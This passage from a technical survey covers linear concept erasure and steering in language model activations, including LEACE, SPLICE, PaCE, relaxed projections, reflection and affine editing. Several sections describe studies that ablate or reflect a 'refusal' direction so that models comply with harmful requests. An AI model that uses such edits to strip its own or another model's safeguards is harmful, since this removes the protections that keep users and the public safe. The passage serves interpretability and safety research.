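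The constant shift keeps the overall mean at μ. It doesn't affect guardedness, because it moves all class means equally, but it does change the activations that the model's later layers receive. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that LEACE is equivalent to projecting out the difference in means if the activations have zero mean, equal variance in all directions and no correlations between coordinates.

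The difference between oblique and orthogonal edits can be large in a language model. Belrose and colleagues used either LEACE or SAL to remove part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several models. SAL is an orthogonal method that matches mean projection when there are two classes. The original LLaMA 7B had a prediction loss of 0.69 bits per byte of text, and removing random directions left it unchanged. LEACE raised the loss to 1.73 and SAL raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

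Since both methods remove the same differences between class means, the extra loss under SAL is a side effect. An experimenter using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. SAL also omits the constant shift, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the slant. LEACE does not rule out damage either. In Pythia 6.9B, it raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, well above the token-frequency figure of 2.66 for that model.

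LEACE can lengthen a vector because its projection is oblique, whereas an orthogonal projection never does. For example, moving (0, 2) to (−1.5, 2) increases the length from 2 to 2.5. In some models, applying LEACE at successive layers made the activations grow until the computation broke down. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance unchanged. The mixture still guards the concept because both projections send the differences between class means to zero.

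### Sparing a correlated concept

LEACE treats all variation in the activations as equally worth keeping, but an experimenter may care more about preserving a particular concept correlated with the target. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLICE, which removes linear information about the target concept while leaving the covariance between the activations and a second label unchanged. SPLICE subtracts along the same directions as LEACE and SAL but projects the activations onto a different subspace.

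Holstege and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier is retrained on the edited activations without a penalty on its weights, the choice of plane does not affect its predictions. But the choice usually matters in a causal test, because the language model's later layers stay fixed.

They tested this at the last layer of Llama models with prompts about professions. They aimed to remove gender stereotypes, such as the association of "plumber" with men, and keep factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's male-stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all brought this below 1. The multiplier for factual gender fell from 15.7 to 5.9 after SAL and 12.1 after LEACE, but rose to 24.3 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE lowered it from 19.0 to 13.4. Preserving a covariance therefore does not guarantee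 that the model's behaviour is preserved. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where many causal tests intervene.

He et al. proved that if a two-valued concept is correlated with a two-valued task label, no such edit can guard the concept both overall and within each task group while keeping any linear information about the task. Suppose an edit gives male and female nurses the same mean activation, n, and male and female surgeons the same mean, s. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons, the women's overall mean is 0.8n + 0.2s and the men's is 0.2n + 0.8s. These means differ by 0.6(n − s), so guarding gender overall requires n = s, which makes nurses and surgeons linearly indistinguishable too. Balancing the data so that the same share of women and men are nurses removes the conflict, because the two overall means are then equal.

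*PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used oblique projection to spare many concepts at once. It illustrates the method by removing "red" from an activation for "red apple". Let the direction for "red" be (1, 0), the direction for "apple" be (0.6, 0.8), and the activation be their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Orthogonal projection to remove "red" leaves (0, 0.8), so it also removes the part of "apple" that lies along "red". PaCE first writes the activation as 1 × "red" + 1 × "apple" and then deletes the "red" term, which leaves all of "apple", (0.6, 0.8).

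In a real model, the method needs directions for all the concepts that the edit should preserve. Luo and colleagues took 40,000 common words, had GPT-4 write about 30 short contexts for each, and extracted a direction for each word from the model's activations on those contexts. With more directions than dimensions, an activation has infinitely many decompositions, so PaCE favours those that use few concepts. It then sets the coefficients of unwanted concepts to zero and keeps the part of the activation that the directions do not reconstruct. Because the selected concepts depend on the activation, the edit is no longer one fixed matrix, and the equal-means theorem does not guarantee that it works.

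Luo and colleagues tested PaCE for making chat models' answers less harmful, and measured the side effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. LLaMA-2 7B scored 43.4% unedited, 34.1% after orthogonal projection along a single "harmful" direction, and 37.1% with PaCE, which removed the top 50 unwanted concepts. The 13B model scored 54.9%, 52.9% and 54.1% in the same three conditions. PaCE lowered scores less while targeting more concepts, although part of the difference may come from which concepts each method removed.

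### Comparing the methods

For a two-class concept, mean projection and LEACE both take little enough compute to run in the same experiment. Both make the class means equal, so if they affect the model's behaviour very differently, the difference must come from side effects or from information that a linear classifier cannot detect. The guarantees in the table hold for the data used to fit each method and do not cover nonlinear classifiers.

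| Method | Guarantee | Directions removed (two classes) | Cost | Main failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | None until the directions together span the difference in means | Often a dozen or more | One trained classifier per round | Removes unrelated information |
| Mean projection | Linear guardedness | 1 | Two averages | Outliers; loss of correlated information |
| RLACE | Exact solution for some losses, including squared error, but not for logistic loss | Set in advance; 1 was enough for gender | Gradient-based training, about 100 times slower than LEACE | Training may stop short of full removal |
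| LEACE | Linear guardedness with the least mean squared change | 1 | Class means and a covariance matrix | Outliers; can lengthen activations |
| SPLICE | Linear guardedness and an unchanged covariance with a second label | 1 | As LEACE, plus the second label | Larger changes; unreliable in middle layers |
| PaCE | None | Varies with the activation | A large dictionary and a new decomposition for each activation | Concepts missing from the dictionary |

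## Setting the strength: from removal to reflection

Finding the concept subspace leaves open how far to move an activation's components within it. The interpolated projection matrix sets this with a single number, the strength α:

P_α = αP_N + (1 − α)I

*Removing refusal in LLMs* (Rocchetti, 2026) uses this form to switch between removing a concept and reversing it. Applied to h, the matrix gives α times the projected activation plus 1 − α times the original. As α rises from 0 to 1, the edited activation moves in a straight line from h to its projection. Beyond 1, it continues along the same line and reaches the mirror image of h at α = 2.

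The matrix predates language models. Mathematicians call it a relaxed projection and use it in algorithms that search for a point common to several sets. *Linear Convergence of Projection Algorithms* (2016) calls it under-relaxed for α ≤ 1 and over-relaxed for α ≥ 1.

### One multiplier for the concept components

Let P_R be the orthogonal projection onto the concept subspace, so that P_N = I − P_R. Substituting this gives

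P_α = α(I − P_R) + (1 − α)I = I − αP_R

The edit therefore subtracts α times the concept component, which is how Hao and Linzen define their intervention on BERT. Now split h into its nullspace part n = P_Nh and its concept part r = P_Rh. The matrix leaves n alone and multiplies r by 1 − α:

P_αh = n + (1 − α)r

In the terms of linear algebra, P_α has eigenvalue 1 for every direction in the nullspace and eigenvalue 1 − α for every direction in the concept subspace. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches, shrinks or flips a vector whose line it does not change.) The value of 1 − α determines what the edit does:

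- Below α = 0, the multiplier is greater than 1 and the edit amplifies the concept components.
- Between 0 and 1, it weakens them without changing their sign.
- At 1, it removes them.
- Between 1 and 2, it reverses their sign and reduces their size.
- At 2, it reverses their sign and keeps their size.
- Above 2, it reverses and enlarges them. At α = 5, for example, the multiplier is −4.

Take w = (0.6, 0.8) as the only concept direction and h = (2, 1). The dot product w·h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so r = (1.2, 1.6) and n = (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting α times r from h gives these results:

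| α | Multiplier | Edited activation | Component along w | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 | 17 |
| 0 | 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | (−1.6, −3.8) | −4 | 17 |

In *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) observed that removal (strength 1) left activations from harmful and harmless requests between the two clusters, while reflection (strength 2) moved them into the opposite cluster.

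Negative strengths are useful when a model underuses some information. In *GeoPID*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited models that answer questions about images. They amplified the image tokens' components along directions that the text tokens hardly occupied. Across 22 models and 14 benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 7.63% relative to the unedited models. The edit removes no direction, so an experimenter could undo it exactly.

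When the concept subspace has several directions, P_α multiplies the component along each by the same number. With two directions, reflection changes the sign of both components, which is a half-turn in the plane they span. This suits a concept with two opposite values, but it can fail for a concept with three, such as number in Slovene, where nouns can be singular, dual or plural. If the three class means form an equilateral triangle centered on the origin, a half-turn sends each mean to a point opposite its old position, between the other two, so no class turns into another.

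One can also give each direction its own multiplier. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with language identity in *Beyond Accuracy*, using parallel translations of mathematics problems. Their operator shrinks a direction more when differences between languages account for more of its variance. Even at full strength, it only weakens a direction that also varies for other reasons, so a strength of 1 does not always mean removal.

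### How the edit changes length

The parts n and r are orthogonal, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of the edited activation:

‖P_αh‖² = ‖n‖² + (1 − α)²‖r‖²

Since ‖n‖² = ‖h‖² − ‖r‖², this becomes

‖P_αh‖² = ‖h‖² − α(2 − α)‖r‖²

*Unrestricted iterations of relaxed projections in Hilbert space* (Güntürk and Thao, 2019) gives the same identity for projections onto any closed subspace. If the activation has a concept component, every strength between 0 and 2 shortens it, because the factor α(2 − α) is positive there, and it is shortest at α = 1. At α = 2 the factor is zero and the length is unchanged, and above 2 the activation gets longer. In the example, ‖h‖² = 5 and ‖r‖² = 4, so α = 3 gives a squared length of 5 + 3 × 4 = 17.

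Strengths equally far below and above 1, such as α = −1 and α = 3 in the table, give edited activations of the same length on opposite sides of the boundary. Length alone therefore can't be used to tell whether the edit has reversed the concept. The distance an activation moves, |α|‖r‖, differs between the two edits. It is 2 for α = −1 and 6 for α = 3. Reflection moves each activation twice as far as removal but preserves its length, so a control matched on only one of these quantities may differ on the other.

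The change in length can also affect information outside the concept subspace. Most current language models divide an activation by a measure of its overall size before a layer's components receive it. Suppose a layer divides by the length. In the example, the nullspace part n has length 1 throughout, but h has length √5 before the edit and 1 after removal. After rescaling, n is therefore about 2.2 times as large as it was before the edit. At α = 3, it is about 54% of its original rescaled size, and at α = 2 it is unchanged.

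These figures exaggerate the effect because r makes up 80% of the squared length of h. If it made up 4%, removal would shorten the activation by only 2%. A strength of 5 would still lengthen it by 26%, since the squared length rises by 15 × 4%, and rescaling would then shrink the nullspace part to 79% of its former value. So raising the strength to get a clearer reversal also disturbs other information. This calculation assumes an idealised rescaling step. Some models first subtract the average of the activation's entries, and a reflection can change that average.

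The length formula requires an orthogonal projection, so it does not apply to LEACE. In the example from the previous section, LEACE turned (h₁, h₂) into (−0.75h₂, h₂). Moving twice as far still exchanges the two class means, but it does not preserve lengths. For example, it turns (0, 2) into (−3, 2), which raises the length from 2 to about 3.6. The rules below for undoing and repeating edits do hold for LEACE, because they require only that projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once.

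### Why weakening does not erase information

At any strength other than 1, the concept components are still there, multiplied by a known number that is not zero. Dividing by that number restores them. Written as a matrix, the inverse is

P_α⁻¹ = I + [α/(1 − α)]P_R

At α = 0.5, the inverse doubles the concept components. At α = 0.9, it multiplies them by 10, and at α = 2, it reflects them again. At α = 1, the formula divides by zero and no inverse exists, because activations that differ only in their concept components all map to the same point.

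A new probe can build the inverse of the edit into its weights. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, state this for any invertible affine change of the activations. If f is the original probe and g is the change, the new probe applies g⁻¹ and then f, so every input keeps its original score. For a single direction w, the new weight vector is w/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, the example activation becomes (0.92, −0.44), and its dot product with w is 0.2. A probe with weights 10w restores the original value of 2. After reflection, the new weight vector is −w.

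Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, observe that the lowest loss a linear probe can reach is the same after any invertible linear transformation. Their loss formula allows a penalty on large weights, and with that penalty the observation does not always hold. If the penalty is on the squared length of the weights, it is 100 times as large for 10w as for w. Training may then produce smaller weights and less confident predictions, so a retrained probe can do worse at α = 0.9 even though the edit destroyed no information.

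Reflection avoids this problem because it preserves lengths and angles. As *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) explains, a penalty on the squared length of the weights has the same effect before and after such a transformation. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values can have a different effect. To reproduce the scores of a probe with weights (1, 0) after reflection along (0.6, 0.8), the new probe needs weights (0.28, −0.96). Their squared length is still 1, but their absolute values sum to 1.24, up from 1.

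Weakening a concept makes its classes harder to separate only if noise enters after the edit. Suppose singular activations average 1 along w and plural ones −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. Setting α = 0.9 shrinks the averages to 0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.05, so the gap between the averages is still four standard deviations. If later layers then add unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 along w, the gap falls to 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.8 without the edit. Weakening therefore makes a concept more vulnerable to later interference, but it doesn't remove information at the point of the edit.

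Punglia and colleagues compared retrained probes with frozen probes, which were trained on unedited activations and then applied to edited ones. The probes had to tell eleven languages apart. Retrained probes never fell below 99.7% accuracy across strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, or across different layers and numbers of directions. Removing ten directions at full strength lowered the accuracy of frozen probes to between 24% and 36% in three of the four models, but only to about 95% in the fourth.

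The results at partial strength are consistent with the algebra but do not test it cleanly. Retrained probes also succeeded at strength 1, where no inverse exists, so they must have used language information outside the removed subspace. They could have done the same at strength 0.5. A cleaner test would use a subspace whose full removal reduces a retrained probe to chance accuracy, then check whether accuracy returns at strength 0.9.

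The model's later layers resemble a frozen probe, because the experimenter does not retrain them. A unit with weight vector v receives v·n + (1 − α)(v·r) from the edited activation, so at α = 0.9 it receives a tenth of the original concept signal. The effect depends on how the model uses that signal. An MLP unit that activates only when the component along w exceeds 0.5 will activate at the original value of 2 but not at the edited value of 0.2, just as if the experimenter had removed the concept. A computation that depends only on the component's sign will give the same result as before the edit, because 0.2 is still positive.

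For the same reason, accuracy can hide the effect of weakening a subspace. Suppose BERT chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether a sum of evidence is positive, and the number subspace contributes most of that sum. Halving the subspace's contribution often doesn't change the sum's sign, so accuracy hardly falls even though BERT relies on the subspace. But the probabilities of the two verbs move closer together, so it is worth recording probabilities as well as accuracy in a graded experiment.

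### Repeating the edit

Experimenters often edit several layers, so they need to know how repeated edits combine. The rule comes from multiplying out the definition rather than from a published result. Since P_R² = P_R,

P_αP_β = (I − αP_R)(I − βP_R) = I − (α + β − αβ)P_R = P_(α+β−αβ)

Two edits to the same subspace, with strengths α and β, multiply the concept component by (1 − α)(1 − β). Two edits at strength 0.5 therefore leave a quarter of the component, the same as one edit at 0.75. Removal sets the component to zero, so repeating it changes nothing, and no later edit at any strength can bring the component back. Two reflections cancel because −1 times −1 is 1. Two edits at strength 3 restore the original sign and make the component four times as large.

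Under this rule, opposite strengths also do not cancel. One schedule that Punglia and colleagues used on the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B weakened language components at strength 0.3 in layers 10 to 19 and amplified them at −0.3 in layers 20 to 27. If the subspace were the same in every layer and the layers added nothing new to it, the ten weakenings would multiply the components by 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so a strength that looks mild at each layer would come close to removing them. The eight amplifications would then multiply the remainder by 1.3⁸, or about 8.2, and bring the components back to only 23% of their original size.

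A real transformer differs from this calculation because every layer writes to the residual stream between edits. An invented example shows how much that matters. Let the component along w start at 2, let each of three layers add 1, and let the experimenter edit the stream after every layer:

| Strength at every layer | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
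| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −6 | 10 | −22 |

Of the strengths in the table, only removal gives a result that does not depend on what the layers write. When each edit halves the component, it settles near 1, where each edit removes as much as the layer has just added. Reflection flips the sign of the accumulated component at every layer, so the second edit restores the original sign of the older content and reverses what the second layer has just written. A strength of 3 also flips the sign each time, but the component grows rapidly.

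In a trained model, what a layer adds usually depends on its input. Suppose the component is 3 after layer 1, and each later layer adds 1 when the component is positive and subtracts 1 when it is negative. A single reflection after layer 1 then gives −3, −4 and −5 after layers 1, 2 and 3, because the later layers build on the reversed value. Reflecting after every layer gives −3, 4 and −5. One reflection therefore works better than several for making the model treat a singular subject as plural from some point on. Hao and Linzen used this design, editing one layer at a time.

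Where an edit acts within a layer also matters. Rocchetti's experiments applied edits to the stream entering a layer, the attention output and the MLP output. Repeating a removal at all three places does no harm if it uses the same subspace each time. Reflection, however, would be undone at the next layer. Let the component entering a layer be c, and let attention and the MLP output a and m. After reflection at all three places, the layer passes on −(c + a + m). The next layer's input edit turns this back into c + a + m, so that layer's components receive the concept with its original sign. Rocchetti notes that the project did not account for interactions between edits at different layers.

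Subspaces estimated at different layers rarely match exactly, so repeated removal can reintroduce a component along an earlier direction, as the non-orthogonal projections did in the section on INLP. Two successive reflections produce a rotation by twice the angle between their directions. For w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the angle is about 53 degrees. Reflecting (1, 0) along w₁ gives (−1, 0), and reflecting that along w₂ gives (−0.28, 0.96), a rotation of about 106 degrees. If the directions are nearly parallel, the second reflection almost cancels the first.

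Güntürk and Thao proved that if one keeps applying relaxed projections from a finite collection of subspaces, in any order, a vector in a finite-dimensional space travels a finite total distance and converges to a limit. The strengths must lie between 0 and 2 and stay a fixed distance from both. Alternating reflections (strength 2) along w₁ and w₂ would instead rotate the vector indefinitely. The theorem applies only if nothing is added to the vector between projections, so it does not guarantee stability in a transformer.

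### A graded test on bracket depth

In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) varied the strength from 0 to 1 in a small transformer trained on strings of brackets. In the main experiment, each string interleaved six kinds of bracket, and each kind had to balance on its own. After every token, the model had to predict all the brackets that could come next. A closing bracket is allowed only if an earlier opening bracket of the same kind is still unclosed. The number of unclosed brackets of a kind is its stack depth, so the model must at least distinguish zero from nonzero depth for each kind.

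The model had one layer and 64 numbers in each activation, and it made no errors on held-out strings before the intervention. Singh trained a linear probe to predict the depth of one kind of bracket. The probe had a weight vector for each possible depth, and Singh extracted the single direction w that best summarised these vectors. Singh then applied P_α along w, with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The edited activations went straight to the output head, a linear layer that converts each activation into a score for each bracket. As α rose, the share of strings with every prediction correct fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions did not affect accuracy.

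The share of fully correct strings exaggerates the damage at a typical position. Strings had up to 50 tokens, and a model that was right at 90% of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 0.5% of 50-token strings entirely right. Singh also reported accuracy by position, which fell less.

Let d be the linear head's weight vector for one bracket. Because the head is linear, the edit changes that bracket's score by −α(w·h)(d·w), which is proportional to α. The bracket enters or leaves the predicted set when its score crosses a fixed threshold. The graded test's accuracy curve therefore depends on how far the scores were from their thresholds at the start, and does not show the fraction of depth information left at each strength.

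Suppose the component along w equals the depth, and the head permits a closing bracket when that component is above 0.5. At α = 0.75, the components for depths 1, 2 and 3 shrink to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The head still correctly permits closing at depth 3 but wrongly forbids it at depths 1 and 2, although a retrained probe could recover all three depths. At α = 1, the component is zero at every depth, so the head never permits closing.

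The experiment is good evidence that the output head uses something along w. It cannot show how the transformer layer uses stack depth, because the edit comes after attention and the MLP. Singh proposes editing partway through the network as a next step. Singh also takes the sharp fall in accuracy as a sign that no alternative encoding compensates for the loss. That inference is too strong, because the activation could contain a second copy of the depth that doesn't affect the output if the fixed head's weights don't already read it.

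We also don't know whether w carries depth itself. By the final activation, the model must already have encoded which brackets are allowed next, and a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth is above zero. A depth probe can succeed partly by reading this information, and removing it just before the output head will cause errors. An edit before the MLP would let the model use the altered depth in further computation. Reflecting or rescaling the component there could test whether the model's predictions change to match a different depth.

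## Choosing the reference point and the side to move to

The interpolated projection matrix measures concept components from the origin, the activation whose entries are all zero. The origin may not lie between the two classes. Suppose singular activations average 1 along a unit direction w and plural activations average 5. Removal moves both averages to 0, which is lower than either original average. Reflection changes the plural average from 5 to −5 and the singular average from 1 to −1.

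If BERT's later layers treat values below 3 as singular, both classes count as singular after reflection. BERT would then predict "is" every time and score about 50%. That accuracy would look like erasure, even though the edit had made every subject look singular. Removal would give the same score for the same reason.

Measuring from the midpoint, 3, solves the problem. Removal then sends both averages to 3, and reflection exchanges 1 and 5. For any reference point c, the experimenter subtracts c, applies the matrix and adds c back:

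h′ = c + P_α(h − c)

Because P_α = I − αP_R, this is the same as

h′ = P_αh + αP_Rc

Changing the reference point therefore adds the same vector to every edited activation. Only the part of c inside the concept subspace matters, so with one direction the experimenter has to choose a single number, w·c. A retrained probe can offset this shift by changing its constant b, so its accuracy cannot be used to detect a badly placed reference point.

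### Midpoint, mean or boundary

The overall mean is the midpoint between the class means only when the classes are equally common. If 80% of the activations in the example are singular, the overall mean along w is 1.8. A probe's decision boundary may be at a third point, such as 3.4, because training on unbalanced data pushes it towards the rarer class.

| Reference point | Removal sends both averages to | Reflection sends 1 to | Reflection sends 5 to |
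|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (0) | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Overall mean (1.8) | 1.8 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Midpoint (3) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Probe boundary (3.4) | 3.4 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

Reflecting about the midpoint between the two class averages is the only choice that swaps them. Reflecting about the probe's decision boundary reverses every decision that probe makes, but each class average lands slightly away from the other's original position.

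Gaintseva and colleagues derived the affine edit that reverses the sign of the covariance between activations and labels while changing the activations as little as possible on average. This definition of the best reversal favours the overall mean, and the solution is a reflection about that mean, usually at a slant, as in LEACE. It reduces to ordinary reflection about the origin if the activations have zero mean and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1.

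The requirement is only that the edit reverse the difference between the class averages, and reflection about any point does this. Reflection moves each activation by twice its distance from the reference point, so choosing the overall mean minimizes the average squared movement. But in the unbalanced example, this choice puts the singular average at 2.6, still on the singular side of 3. The optimal edit can therefore fail to make singular subjects look plural. Estimating the overall mean from balanced data avoids this problem.

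### The case for an explicit reference point

*Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that earlier methods assumed, without justification, that a behaviour is absent at the origin. A model's typical level of a behaviour is rarely zero, and its activations often lie far from the origin. For example, if two classes average 20 and 24 along w, removal about the origin moves them by 20 and 24, although they are only 4 apart, while removal about their midpoint, 22, moves each by 2.

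Their method, affine concept editing, uses one class mean as the reference point. With μ₀ for the mean of the class without the behaviour and δ for the difference in means, the formula is

h′ = h − P_Rh + P_Rμ₀ + tδ

The number t sets the final value of each activation's concept component, not the size of the change. At t = 0, every activation gets the average concept component of the class without the behaviour, which is removal about that class's mean. At t = 1, every activation gets the average component of the class with the behaviour. In the earlier example, with singular as the starting class, t = 0 places every activation at 1 along w, and t = 1 places every activation at 5.

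A common alternative, contrastive activation addition, adds a multiple of δ. Adding δ once moves the singular average from 1 to 5, but also moves the plural average from 5 to 9. The result depends on where an activation started, whereas affine editing aims to make t alone determine the behaviour.

Marshall and colleagues tested this on refusal in ten open models, using another language model to judge whether each response was a refusal. In Llama 3 8B, affine editing brought the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests closer together than addition did. The rates matched best when the edit went somewhat beyond the class means, so the means did not fully determine the behaviour. Replacing the projection with LEACE did not help and often made control worse.

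Directional ablation about the origin made Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, produce strings of meaningless characters, while the affine edit left its text coherent. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. This fits the argument about distance from the origin, but the evidence comes from one model, and they illustrate the collapse with a single prompt rather than reporting how often it occurs.

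Later comparisons do not show a general advantage for affine editing. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found in *COSMIC* that the largest Llama and Qwen models they tested responded strongly to ablation about the origin, while two Gemma models responded better to affine edits. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reference point, because they applied the ablation in every layer and the affine edit in only one.

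The same study tried to restore refusal in five models that rarely refused. A moderate affine edit towards refusal reduced harmful compliance, but stronger edits had inconsistent effects and increased harmful compliance in one model. Siu and colleagues take this as evidence against both the linear and the affine picture, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Behaviour can change unevenly even when the position along w changes steadily, because the later layers are nonlinear and a large edit may take activations outside the range those layers normally handle.

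*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, compared five methods on three models. Ablation about the origin and affine editing were the most effective at changing refusal and bias, and neither was consistently better. All five methods had side effects. For example, edits meant to reduce false statements also shifted the models' political answers by up to 25% to the right in some cases and 28% to the left in others. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that last-layer activations lie far from the origin, so edits about the origin also alter ordinary text. However, it also found that on some models an affine offset changes even more of the harmless answers.

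### Moving activations in only one direction

A reflection about the midpoint turns singular into plural and plural into singular, but for some purposes only one of these changes is wanted. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, and scored how well each image matched the word "motorcycle". When the prompt asked for a horse, two kinds of reflection and a one-directional edit all raised the score from 49 to about 69. When the prompt asked for a motorcycle, the reflections produced horses instead and lowered the score from 71 to about 53, while the one-directional edit left it at 71.

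That edit, MidSteer, measures how strongly an activation expresses "horse", subtracts that amount of "horse" and adds the same amount of "motorcycle". It does this in whitened coordinates, where an activation with no component along "horse" does not change. The method works here because most images show neither object. If every example belongs to one of two classes, as with singular and plural subjects, less of one means more of the other, and the formula becomes a reflection again.

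For two such classes, an affine edit along w that moves the singular average to the plural average and leaves the plural average in place must give every activation the same value along w. A map of the form at + b that sends both 1 and 5 to 5 must have a = 0. Affine concept editing does this at t = 1, which erases all variation along w. To keep that variation, the edit has to treat the two sides differently.

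AlterRep, the method Ravfogel and colleagues developed for their study of relative clauses, does this by checking signs. INLP supplies k orthogonal unit directions w₁ to w_k, and the experimenter chooses a side and a positive scale a. With n for the nullspace part of h, the edits are

positive side: h⁺ = n + a Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

negative side: h⁻ = n − a Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

AlterRep flips the sign of any component that isn't already on the chosen side. It then multiplies the size of every component by a.

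Because the directions are orthogonal, the dot product of h⁺ with any wᵢ is a|wᵢ·h|. This is positive unless the original component was exactly zero, so every INLP classifier now predicts the positive class. Reflection doesn't guarantee that the classifiers will agree. For example, if an activation has components 2 and −0.5 along two directions, the two classifiers disagree. Reflection changes the components to −2 and 0.5, so they still disagree. AlterRep at scale 1 gives 2 and 0.5 for the positive side, or −2 and −0.5 for the negative side. INLP classifiers are likely to disagree because the later directions predict the concept less reliably.

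The two kinds of edit are closely related. When AlterRep flips a component, it multiplies it by −a, while P_α multiplies it by 1 − α. Setting these equal gives

α = 1 + a

Setting a = 1 in AlterRep or α = 2 in the interpolated matrix therefore gives an exact mirror image. Ravfogel and colleagues used a = 4, which multiplies a flipped component by −4. This matches α = 5, the strength that gave Hao and Linzen their largest effects. When AlterRep keeps a component's sign, it multiplies the component by a instead, which corresponds to α = 1 − a. With a = 4, AlterRep applies a strength of 5 or −3 to each direction, depending on whether it flips the sign.

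Ravfogel and colleagues saw more errors at large scales (a = 8 and, to a lesser degree, a = 6), even in control sentences that the edit should not have affected. They suggest that the edit had moved the activations too far from those BERT normally produces.

AlterRep also depends on the origin. Its guarantee covers classifiers of the form w·h, with no constant b. In the example with averages of 1 and 5, typical activations are already on the positive side, so a positive edit at scale 1 changes nothing. Measuring from the midpoint c would correct this by replacing wᵢ·h with wᵢ·(h − c) and adding c back at the end. A positive edit at scale 1 would then move 1 to 5 and leave 5 unchanged.

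Hao and Linzen likewise assume that negating the coordinates in the number subspace encodes the opposite number, which makes the origin their reference point. Their high strength may have compensated for an off-centre origin, though they did not test this explanation. Suppose the class averages are −1 and 3, with the boundary at 1. Reflection about the origin moves −1 only as far as the boundary, but a strength of 5 moves −1 to 4 and 3 to −12, so both averages cross the boundary. If the averages were 1 and 5, with the boundary at 3, no strength could move both across it when the edit acts about the origin.

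### Deriving the opposite from erasure

AlterRep guarantees which side an activation lands on, but not that it looks like a typical member of the other class. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, approached this problem by considering what perfect erasure requires. Singular and plural activations must have identical distributions after erasure, or some classifier could still tell them apart. To keep as much other information as possible, the original activation must also be recoverable from the erased one and its label. An ideal eraser therefore uses a separate invertible map for each class to send all classes to the same distribution.

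Such an eraser also provides a way to change the concept. To make a singular activation plural, one applies the singular map and then runs the plural map backwards:

h′ = f_plural⁻¹(f_singular(h))

Suppose singular activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and plural activations have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Each class's map can subtract the class mean and divide by the class standard deviation. The singular map takes an activation of 1.5 to 1, because 1.5 is one standard deviation above the singular mean. Inverting the plural map then gives 6, which is one standard deviation above the plural mean. Reflecting 1.5 about 3, the midpoint between the two means, would instead give 4.5, which is below the plural mean.

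Matching distributions does not determine which singular activation corresponds to which plural one. If both distributions are symmetric, the map from singular to plural could also reverse the order, and 1.5 would become 4. Saillenfest resolves this by assuming that an activation and its counterpart differ mainly by the shift between the class centres. The method repeatedly rotates the activations and reshapes each coordinate towards a normal distribution, separately for each class. Its first step moves both class medians to zero, which accounts for this shift.

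MUtE also needs a classifier to decide which map to apply. If the classifier is wrong, the edit moves the activation in roughly the wrong direction. In theory the method requires perfect classification, and it handles only concepts with separate categories.

Saillenfest tested gender changes on embeddings of 628 short texts from biographies, using a separate model to turn each edited embedding back into text. The test used the true gender labels. After editing with MUtE, 85% of the gendered words had the target gender, compared with 46% after adding the difference in means and 65% after a linear map that matched the classes' means and covariances. A linear approximation of MUtE reached 92%, so the improvement did not depend on a nonlinear edit at the final step.

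MUtE also changed more of the text besides gender. In one example, it correctly changed "he" to "she" but also moved a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. Its texts scored 33 for word overlap with correctly gender-swapped texts, compared with about 61 for the two simpler methods. Saillenfest argues that the simpler methods score well because they barely change the text. That can't explain the whole gap, because embeddings of the correctly swapped texts reached both 98% gender agreement and an overlap of 79. The experiment measures how well an edit changes an embedding's content, and does not test whether a language model uses gender in its predictions.

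### Setting a continuous variable

Some concepts vary by degree and have no opposite side to move to. For example, English speakers can say "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) presents an edit that moves such a variable to any chosen value.

They first compress the activations to a small number of coordinates, z, that capture most of their variation, and rescale each to have variance 1. A regression then predicts the variable as ŷ = β₀ + β·z. To reach a target y*, the edit adds

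Δz = [(y* − ŷ) / ‖β‖²] β

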